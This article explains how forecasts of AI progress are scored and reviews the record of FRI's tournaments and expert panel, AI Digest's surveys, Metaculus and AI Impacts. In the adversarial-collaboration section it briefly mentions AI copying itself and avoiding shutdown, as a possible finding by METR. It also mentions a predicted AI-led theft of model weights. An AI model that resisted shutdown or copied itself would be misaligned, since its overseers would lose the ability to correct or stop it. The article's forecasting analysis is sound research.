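Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is slightly better. The median forecasts were on the right side of 50% for two of the three events, but the 30% forecast accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total error.

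This is very weak evidence that the forecasters lacked skill. If OpenAI had not raised the 30% rating, the score would have been 0.124. The abandoned persuasion question, to which the median respondent gave 40%, could have moved the average to 0.233 or 0.283, depending on the answer.

The result would not be surprising even if all three probabilities had been exactly right. If the events had been unrelated, the chance of all three happening would have been 12% (0.60 × 0.30 × 0.65). They were related, so the chance could have been as high as 30%. One strong new model could have raised all three ratings, and OpenAI could have prevented all three rises by no longer publishing ratings. The three questions therefore provide less evidence than three unrelated ones would.

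### Forecasts of numbers and dates

When forecasters give a range for a number, the simplest test is to count how often the true value falls inside it. An 80% range should contain the true value about 80% of the time. In AI Digest's survey, the share of respondents' 80% ranges that contained the true value varied from 58% for AI companies' revenue to 87% for a coding benchmark. But all 111 revenue ranges were forecasts of the same number, so they are closer to one test than to 111 separate tests.

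We can sometimes detect overconfidence before anyone knows the answer. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) examined readers' forecasts about the future of AI, given as ranges they were 90% confident would contain the answer. When asked how the best AI system would rank against people in a programming contest, readers gave ranges that were so narrow, and differed so much, that at most half of them could contain the answer.

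Those readers could have guaranteed success by answering "between 0% and 100%". To prevent this, a standard scoring rule adds a penalty for width:

score for an 80% range = width + 10 × distance from the range to the true value

Lower scores are better, and a range that contains the true value is scored on its width alone. The survey's revenue question had an answer of $30.4 billion. A range of $10–25 billion would have scored 69, which is its width of 15 plus 10 times the 5.4 by which it missed. A range of $10–40 billion would have scored 30, and one of $0–200 billion would have scored 200.

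Researchers can score a forecast of a date by turning it into several yes-or-no questions about whether the event will happen by a given deadline. At one point, the median date on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. If that range covered the middle half of the probability, the forecast gave a 25% chance by March 2029, 50% by February 2033 and 75% by June 2041. Each of these probabilities gets a Brier score once the answer is known, so researchers can partly test the forecast by 2029. To score a whole date forecast, they often add up the Brier scores for every possible deadline.

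### Naive forecasts and held-back data

A good score may only mean that the questions were easy. Suppose five of 100 rare events happen. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.06 looks excellent compared with someone who always answered 50% and scored 0.25, but someone who gave every event a 5% chance would have scored a better 0.0475. Researchers therefore compare forecasters with a naive forecast, a simple rule such as "no change" or "the trend continues" that a forecaster should be able to beat.

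Which naive rule is hard to beat depends on the subject. In AI Digest's survey, "no change" would have beaten the median forecast of public concern about technology but done much worse on AI companies' revenue. Individual forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament failed to beat either "no change" or a simple trend. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events or slowly changing quantities. The analyst should choose the naive rule before seeing the results. "The trend continues" can mean the trend since 2019 or since 2024, and someone who chooses afterwards can make almost any forecaster look good or bad.

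An analyst can test a trend without waiting for new events by fitting it to older data and comparing it with newer data held back from the fit. Holding back the latest points works best because a point chosen at random usually has neighbours on both sides, and filling a gap is easier than predicting what comes next. The test can expose a complicated curve that matches the past closely but predicts badly. However, an analyst who tries ten curves and keeps the one that best matches the held-back data has in effect used those data in the fit, and needs new data for a fair test.

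METR's time horizons allow a small test of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so it could not have affected the doubling times that METR had published in January (196 days since 2019, 89 days since 2024). Starting from the 5 hours 20 minutes that METR had measured for Opus 4.5, the two trends give these predictions:

| | 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 |
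|---|---|
| Predicted with a 196-day doubling time | about 6 h 55 min |
| Predicted with an 89-day doubling time | about 9 h 25 min |
| METR's headline estimate | 11 h 59 min |
| METR's lowest adjusted estimate | 5 h 20 min |

The headline estimate seems to fit the faster trend better, but METR's range of estimates for the model includes both predictions, so one more model could not settle which trend was right. The starting figure is also probably a little too high, because it predates METR's March correction.

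AI forecasting models need stricter tests because their training data may include the outcomes. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench, which FRI created, avoids this problem by using only questions about events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) instead held back questions from May to August 2025 for testing. This gives faster results but works only if the model's training data contain nothing from that period.

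### Why a hit rate cannot show calibration

The *State of AI Report*, a yearly review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. The State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025. The report never edits a prediction's wording after publication, and it gives a reason for each grade so that readers can dispute it.

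But the authors did not attach probabilities to their predictions, so readers cannot tell whether a hit rate of 48% is good. If the authors gave each prediction a 50% chance, they should have expected about 35 hits, and 33 would be excellent. If they gave each one an 80% chance, they should have expected 55 and were badly overconfident. If they gave each one only a 20% chance, 33 hits would mean they were far too cautious.

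The State of AI Report says that it mostly predicts unusual events, and that it could have scored well by predicting that nothing unusual would happen. This is a fair defence of a low hit rate, but without probabilities readers can't judge how unusual the events were. One of the report's open predictions is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a leading company's private model by 2027. If this doesn't happen, readers won't be able to tell whether its authors thought it was 5% or 60% likely.

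Grading also requires judgement. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses. The success rate is 20% if partial hits count as misses, 45% if they earn half credit and 70% if they count as hits. The forecasters grade their own predictions and advise readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

But they are strict about deadlines. In 2023, they predicted that within a year someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They marked this as a miss, even though it came true later. They were right to, because without a deadline they could have waited indefinitely for the prediction to come true.

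### Questions that resolve decades away

Forecasts of what AI will do by 2100 can't be checked for decades. One substitute is to judge forecasters by their accuracy on short-range questions. In FRI's 2022 tournament, that accuracy had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so it gave little reason to favor higher or lower estimates of that risk.

Researchers can also check whether someone's forecasts are consistent with each other. A person who gives an event a 10% chance of happening by 2050 and a 5% chance by 2100 has made a mistake, whether or not the event happens. But consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

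Another substitute is to score people on how well they predict one another. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed the following method:

1. Recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into independent groups.
2. Ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Give larger prizes to people whose predictions are closer to that median.

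If you expect another group to research a question carefully and answer it well, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same. But people could also agree without doing the research. Suppose three forecasters win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They can win by all writing zero. But if two of them know that the third always does the research, and they expect careful research to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do the research too in order to win.

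The method can also give people a reason to hide what they know. A forecaster who finds an obscure article may ignore it because the other group probably hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰). This assumes that they search independently. People with similar backgrounds who read the same sources would be more likely to all miss it.

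Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, to ordinary scoring against the outcome, or to a control group with no reward for accuracy. Reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as those from ordinary scoring, and both sets were more accurate than the control group's. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, notes that the participants were predicting the answers of a separate panel of superforecasters. The experiment is therefore better evidence for predicting a skilled panel than for having two groups predict each other.

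It is also limited evidence about the distant future. Superforecasters have shown their skill on short-range questions, so predicting their answers to such questions is a sensible way to approach the truth. Nobody has a comparable record on questions about 2100. If both groups share a mistaken assumption, reciprocal scoring will reward people for sharing it. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for using the method on long-range questions but acknowledge that it may only help with forecasts one to five years ahead.

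The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament offered bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. The people who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Better judges may see less danger, or people with lower estimates may only have been better at guessing what the others thought.

### FRI's adversarial collaboration

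Researchers can also look for early events that would change people's minds about the distant future. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100.

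The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Over eight weeks, the 22 participants read background material, debated online and spoke by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

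| Median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Three of the six members of the concerned group who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. So even the small change in that group was not mainly a result of the debate.

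The participants then looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues compared these questions using two measures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The value of information is how much one person expects an answer to change their own forecast. The value of discrimination is how much an answer should change the disagreement between two people.

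For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might think that a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. They might lower their forecast to 6.2% if it happens and raise it to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are consistent because they average to the original forecast:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

A question about a dramatic event can have no value of information. The Forecasting Research Institute published an example with the study's data and code, in which the event is a cyberattack that kills or injures at least 100 people. If someone puts the risk from AI at 3% and would still put it at 3% after such an attack, the question has no value for testing that person's view.

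The most useful question for reducing the disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap for the median pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The reduction is small partly because an early event can narrow a gap on average only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a concerned person puts the long-term risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give an early event a 20% chance. If it happens, their long-term forecasts rise to 30% and 3%. Otherwise, they fall to 17.5% and 0.5%. The gap therefore has a 20% chance of becoming 27 points and an 80% chance of becoming 17 points, which averages to the original 19.

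If the concerned person gave the event a 40% chance and the sceptic gave it 10%, its outcome could support one view of the near future over the other and bring their long-term forecasts closer together. However, FRI found that differences over the near future explained little of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would very likely exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% in the concerned group and 90% among the sceptics.

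They disagreed much more about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The groups gave fairly similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics generally started from the assumption that the world changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Benchmark scores and company reports are unlikely to show by 2030 which starting point is right.

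The study is good evidence that time and discussion alone don't settle this dispute, but its measure of the best crux is less certain. FRI chose people because they disagreed strongly, and there were only 11 on each side. The participants also had to guess how they would react to events years away. Other adversarial collaborations seem to change more minds. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed about their own collaborations reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Those projects could usually run new experiments, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

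Another objection is that a single probability is the wrong way to describe such a question. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. CSET argues that this kind of ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, and that other mathematical methods can express it better. A range shows the ignorance but is harder to score, because it would take many similar cases to show that a range from 1/6 to 4/6 was wrong.

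Most of the early questions in FRI's study will resolve in 2030. By then it should be clearer which group understood the near future better, though FRI leaves open how much that should count in favour of that group's forecast for 2100.

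## How accurate have surveys and tournaments been?

Most groups of forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The main exception is a crowd that already believed in fast progress. Its typical forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were fairly close, but it expected AI companies to reach only about half the revenue they did. This evidence comes from a few dozen questions, and nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will match people at most kinds of work.

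### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were either superforecasters, who had records of accurate short-range forecasting, or experts on particular risks. They made forecasts on 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025.

The results on AI were the most surprising. Three questions asked for the best score on a benchmark: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). A fourth asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. FRI calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

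| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Better language models raised all four results, so the outcomes were closely related, and the table is closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the whole set would have been about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'.

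On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. In these examples, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

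That may partly explain why the two groups did about equally well overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The experts might have looked better in a tournament with only AI questions, and the superforecasters might have had the advantage in one with only climate questions. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

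Individual participants failed to beat "no change" or a simple trend, but taking the median of their forecasts on each question improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the distance from an average participant to one in the top sixth. The median probably beat "no change", though the evidence is weak, and it did not beat a simple trend. Someone forecasting the next two or three years should therefore start with the trend and ask experts for specific reasons to depart from it.

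### Short-run accuracy and long-term risk

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of catastrophe by 2100, for AI or for the other risks, so accurate and inaccurate participants held similar views about 2100. This does not show that skill at short-range forecasting is useless for long-range questions, because FRI does not know which long-range forecasts were right.

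Even a real link between skill and views on risk could have gone unnoticed, because a score on 38 questions reflects luck as well as skill. The usual correction is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If reliability was a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. With 169 people, chance can move a correlation by about 0.15 in either direction, so a moderate link could easily look like no link. Most of the participants were also already good forecasters, which leaves less variation in skill to compare.

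The superforecasters underestimated AI progress. This is probably a reason to raise their low estimates of AI risk, but it doesn't prove those estimates wrong. In the tournament, their median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the domain experts. When FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that human-level AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate.

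But the two sides disagree about more than the speed of progress. In FRI's later study of people with opposing views, both sides thought AI would very likely surpass humans this century but disagreed about what would follow. A wrong forecast of the MMLU score is evidence of poor judgement about language models, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superhuman AI would try to harm people or be able to.

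### AI Digest's 2025 survey

AI Digest recruited a very different group, mostly through posts on X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, 73% of the 421 respondents said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Because respondents chose to take part, the results test one community's judgement and may not apply to AI professionals in general.

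They forecast the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The table's starting scores are those after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. The last column shows the rise implied by the median forecast as a percentage of the actual rise, so a figure below 100% means the forecast was too low.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast rise as a share of actual rise |
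|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median made after o3 was about 10% too high. These errors largely cancelled when Epoch AI combined the two groups. The result was also measured on the original problems, about four in ten of which Epoch AI later corrected or removed. A forecaster who predicted the models' mathematical ability exactly, but didn't know some problems were faulty, would have guessed too high.

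The RE-Bench result is also less certain than it looks. The final score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had attempted only five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, in which case the forecast was too low.

Forecasters made their largest errors on Cybench. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would attract scrutiny. This second group underestimated both the companies' willingness to publish high scores and the models' ability.

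The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, 88%, was too high. In Epoch AI's own tests, all the models together had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to reach the forecast. Some respondents had sensibly reasoned that scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum once they pass the middle of the range, but they could not work out the practical maximum from that pattern.

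Epoch AI changed the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. The revision doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 to 12.6 percentage points, but the article still calls it fairly close. With the revised figure, two of the five benchmarks rose at least a third more than the median respondent had expected.

### Revenue and public concern

The same people did worse on questions about the wider world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

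The survey caused part of the error. It gave a starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple. Tripling the corrected figure gives $19.2 billion, so the outdated baseline explains less than a quarter of the gap. The larger mistake was underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

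Some respondents might also have confused annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12, for example) with revenue for the whole year, which would be lower. Of the 33 who explained their answer, nine clearly referred to the annualised figure and two to the full year. The rest were vague, so confusion is possible, but it probably wasn't the main cause.

Public concern about AI rose far less than respondents expected. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem. The share rose from about 0.4% to 0.6%. In a poll of 1,000 people, that is a change from four people to six, so this question is weak evidence of how accurate the respondents were. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a small round number.

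Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the rankings, made much the same mistakes. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmark scores and far too low for revenue. Among AI Futures Project staff, Jonas Vollmer came tenth of 413 and Thomas Larsen sixteenth. The project reported that its staff did best on Cybench and public concern. It also reported that Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo on RE-Bench, in each case after predicting faster progress than occurred.

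Epoch AI, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project produced the survey and also wrote the analysis, and Epoch AI's own tests determined the answer to the FrontierMath question. The groups reported the unflattering results openly. Still, the conclusion that forecasters were "mostly right" about benchmarks is generous, because the forecasts were close on only two of the five questions.

A larger problem is that the results don't support what the AI Futures Project inferred about when human-level machine intelligence will arrive. The project suggested that because the respondents were about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put the world roughly on track for their median date of 2030. Respondents who expected it after 2030 forecast the same benchmarks just as well as those who expected it sooner, so these results give no reason to prefer the earlier date. Those who expected it later scored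 slightly better, but the difference was well within chance.

The two camps can agree about how fast benchmark scores will rise because their disagreement is over what the benchmarks measure. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, disagree in this way. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Someone with that view can expect scores to rise quickly but doubt that higher scores mean AI is much closer to doing ordinary jobs.

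### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's next survey, on AI in 2026, closed on 25 January and has no results yet. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. In one question, respondents forecast the doubling time of METR's time horizons as of 31 December. The prediction site Manifold has a market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, where traders at one point gave about a two-thirds chance that it would be less than four and a half months.

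Cotra has already checked some of her forecasts for the year. In January, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. As she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued. By early March, she thought 24 hours was clearly too low.

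METR's November results, which put the best models' time horizon at about a working week, support her second view. By those figures, her median was too low by roughly three-quarters of a doubling, or three months of progress at the recent pace. But METR used a new set of tasks, which may account for part of the difference.

Her experience with a less precise forecast shows why fixed rules are useful. She had predicted that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. After a run of new AI proofs in the summer, she decided the prediction had clearly failed. When she looked more closely for Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she found the case more ambiguous.

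### FRI's expert panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters every month since summer 2025, with a separate sample of the public. FRI plans to continue until 2028. Because many of the same people return, FRI should eventually be able to identify the members whose forecasts have been accurate and look at their longer-term forecasts.

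Early signs suggest that the panel's typical forecast of AI capabilities is too low. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. The median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

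The size of that surprise is less certain. A reader pointed out in a comment on the article that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2's 33% means it solved five. Earlier leading models had solved one each, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. The standard error of a score of five out of 15 is about 12 percentage points. The question also asks for the highest score by any model on any of several changing problem sets, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be a lucky one. A forecaster who didn't allow for that was wrong about how the question works as well as about AI.

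The panel's forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon are easier to interpret. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the highest measured figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with three days of the survey left, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

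A simple trend would have given these forecasters a clear warning. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. If 80% horizons grow at the same rate as METR's 50% horizons, the trends it published in January give the following values for the end of 2026:

| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Median expert | 3.4 hours |
| Trend since 2019 (doubling every 196 days) | 3.7 hours |
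| Trend since 2024 (doubling every 89 days) | 10.9 hours |

The experts' median is slightly below even the slow trend. They also gave 2030 as the median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours. Extended from the Mythos Preview result, the slow trend would reach that horizon in early 2027. The panel's median forecast may still be right, but only if progress slows sharply.

Medians also leave out much of what panel members think. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty. The top quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Some members may prove very accurate even if the typical member does not.

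Panel members have started to revise their views. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters, who had been more sceptical, moved about twice as far. Their move towards the experts is consistent with learning from the earlier surprises, but nobody can say until 2040 whether it made them more accurate.

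### Questions about what the panel will think

FRI's AGI forecasts are hard to summarise in one date. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, meaning an affordable AI that outperforms top professionals at almost all non-physical work. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, though headlines often omit the condition. Experts' overall chance of AGI reaches 50% in roughly 2057. This is when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, halfway between the experts' conditional median of 2050 and their conditional 75% point of 2065, and 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

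Asking what the panel will agree on gives the question a practical way to resolve, but it can confuse people, including FRI. At LEAP's launch, FRI presented 23% as the chance of a scenario of rapid AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would later choose that scenario as the best match for events. Someone who was sure the scenario would not happen, but expected a fifth of the panel to think it had happened, would have answered 20%. FRI corrected its report and *Introducing LEAP* after outside critics noticed the error.

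### Metaculus on AI questions

Metaculus (2023) examined its own record on AI after a critic claimed that its yes-or-no forecasts were close to chance. The average Brier score was 0.207, a little better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the critic's claim held only for a small selection of questions.

Measured accuracy also depends on when the scored forecasts were made. In one early count of 46 resolved AI questions, the community averaged 0.198 just before the answer was known (lower is better). For the 13 questions that had been open for at least a year, its forecasts from a year ahead averaged 0.254, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Thirteen questions are too few to show that the community had no skill a year ahead, but a critic and a defender of the site could reach opposite verdicts by scoring forecasts from different times.

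AI questions also seem harder to predict than others. At one point, Metaculus's public record showed community forecasts with an average score of 0.126 across all topics and a worse 0.237 on AI. Part of the difference may be because other topics include many questions about unlikely events, which are easy to score well on.

Metaculus did better on questions with a numerical answer. Researchers score these by adding up the error at every possible threshold, and Metaculus argued that its average score of 0.096 would be very hard to get by luck. It accepted that a good record on topics such as hardware might not carry over to forecasts of when general AI will arrive. Its median date for the first general AI system has not been scored, and changes in that date reflect changes of opinion rather than evidence of accuracy.

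### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts has the longest series of expert forecasts and has asked nearly the same questions each time. The table shows the year by which researchers, taken together, gave each of two milestones a 50% chance of being reached. The first is when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the second is when every occupation could be fully automated.

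| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | much later |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The earlier figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2023 survey. The figures for the latest round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

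The two columns are hard to reconcile. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all the tasks in every occupation, so the date for occupations should not be later. In 2024 it was 56 years later, at 2098 instead of 2042. AI Impacts does not know why. Respondents may think of particular jobs that seem to need a human when asked about "every occupation", but not when asked about the more abstract "every task". A journalist could quote either date and report the survey correctly.

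A survey's headline date also depends on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* reanalysed the 2023 data and favoured merging the two questions and showing the full range of responses. It also found that using a different kind of average would have moved the combined forecast a lot, but expressed very little confidence that this would be an improvement.

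Estimates of very unlikely events are even more sensitive to wording. AI Impacts' *FAQ* discusses an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that this is a single, surprising result, and that someone who meant a tiny number would more likely enter 0% or 1% than 5%, the typical answer it received. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't show which way of asking better captures what people believe.

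### Who answered AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for its latest survey of researchers and received 2,052 responses. It used 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The response rate was about 10%, down from 15% in 2023, and both rates are ordinary for a mailing this large. AI Impacts tries to limit bias from nonresponse by paying respondents about $50, sending reminders, and describing the topic only vaguely so that people worried about AI are not especially likely to respond.

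It also tested for bias in the answers about extinction. In 2023, people who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median risk of 5%, the same as everyone else. This is good evidence that activists did not create that result. It is weaker evidence that the forecast dates are unbiased, since they could be biased for other reasons.

The dates may be somewhat later than experts as a whole would give, because the sample has two known gaps. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who did respond expected human-level machines sooner than other respondents. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because AI Impacts finds people through their publications and these companies now publish less. AI Impacts also collected its latest results in December 2024 but published them in September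 2026, by which time events had moved on.

Nobody can score the forecast dates for human-level machines yet, but their steady movement is a warning sign. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way the next revision will go. If anything, each year without human-level machines should push the date slightly later. In AI Impacts' series, the date has moved earlier three times in a row, by 19 years in total. That suggests researchers were slow to react to progress. It is far from proof, because most of the change came in a single step between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was released and AI Impacts widened its sample from two publication venues to six.

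Some of the shorter-term forecasts can be tested soon. In 2023, researchers gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website and fine-tune a language model. Claude Opus 4.6 successfully trained a small chatbot in METR's tests, which suggests that the fine-tuning milestone is close or has already been reached. AI Impacts itself sees little reason to think the surveys' forecasts are highly reliable, and recommends treating them as rough estimates.

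### The direction of the errors

Most errors in forecasting AI capabilities have been underestimates. FRI's tournament participants, its expert panel, AI Digest's respondents on Cybench and OSWorld, and Cotra in 2026 all expected less progress than occurred. The important exceptions were forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and forecasts for FrontierMath made after o3, which were too high. They came from people who expected rapid progress and had just seen a large jump. A forecaster's starting assumptions about AI therefore seem to matter at least as much as general forecasting skill.

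Forecasts of things other than benchmarks have not erred in a consistent direction. AI Digest's respondents underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern, so a standard upward correction for "AI always moves faster than people think" would have improved the revenue forecast but made the public concern forecast worse.

The choice of questions can change the overall verdict as much as the choice of people. About half of AI Digest's questions were about benchmarks related to AI research, where good data already existed. If it had asked five questions about revenue, investment and sales and only one about benchmarks, the main finding might have been that even optimists badly underestimated AI. FRI's tournament had many questions about rare events and slow trends, which favoured naive forecasts.

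Early scoring adds a subtler bias. Suppose well-calibrated forecasters give each of 20 milestones a 10% chance of happening by 2025. About two will happen by then. An analyst who scores only closed questions will see that each of those two was given only a 10% chance and conclude that the forecasters underestimated progress. This analysis leaves out the other 18 forecasts, which did well but are still open.

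FRI's Olympiad question is of this kind because it asked for a date and closed when AI won gold. Without it, the average probabilities on the tournament's AI benchmarks rise to 12% for superforecasters and 30% for experts, so both groups' forecasts were still too low. The bias is more serious for LEAP's early results and Cotra's mid-year scoring, because a record score in May can show that a year-end forecast was too low, but nobody can tell that a forecast was too high until December. Scoring every question on the same date, including those about events that have not happened, would fix this. Once 2026 is over, FRI can do that with its panel's forecasts for the year, and AI Digest can do it with its current survey.

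## How well has AI 2027 held up?

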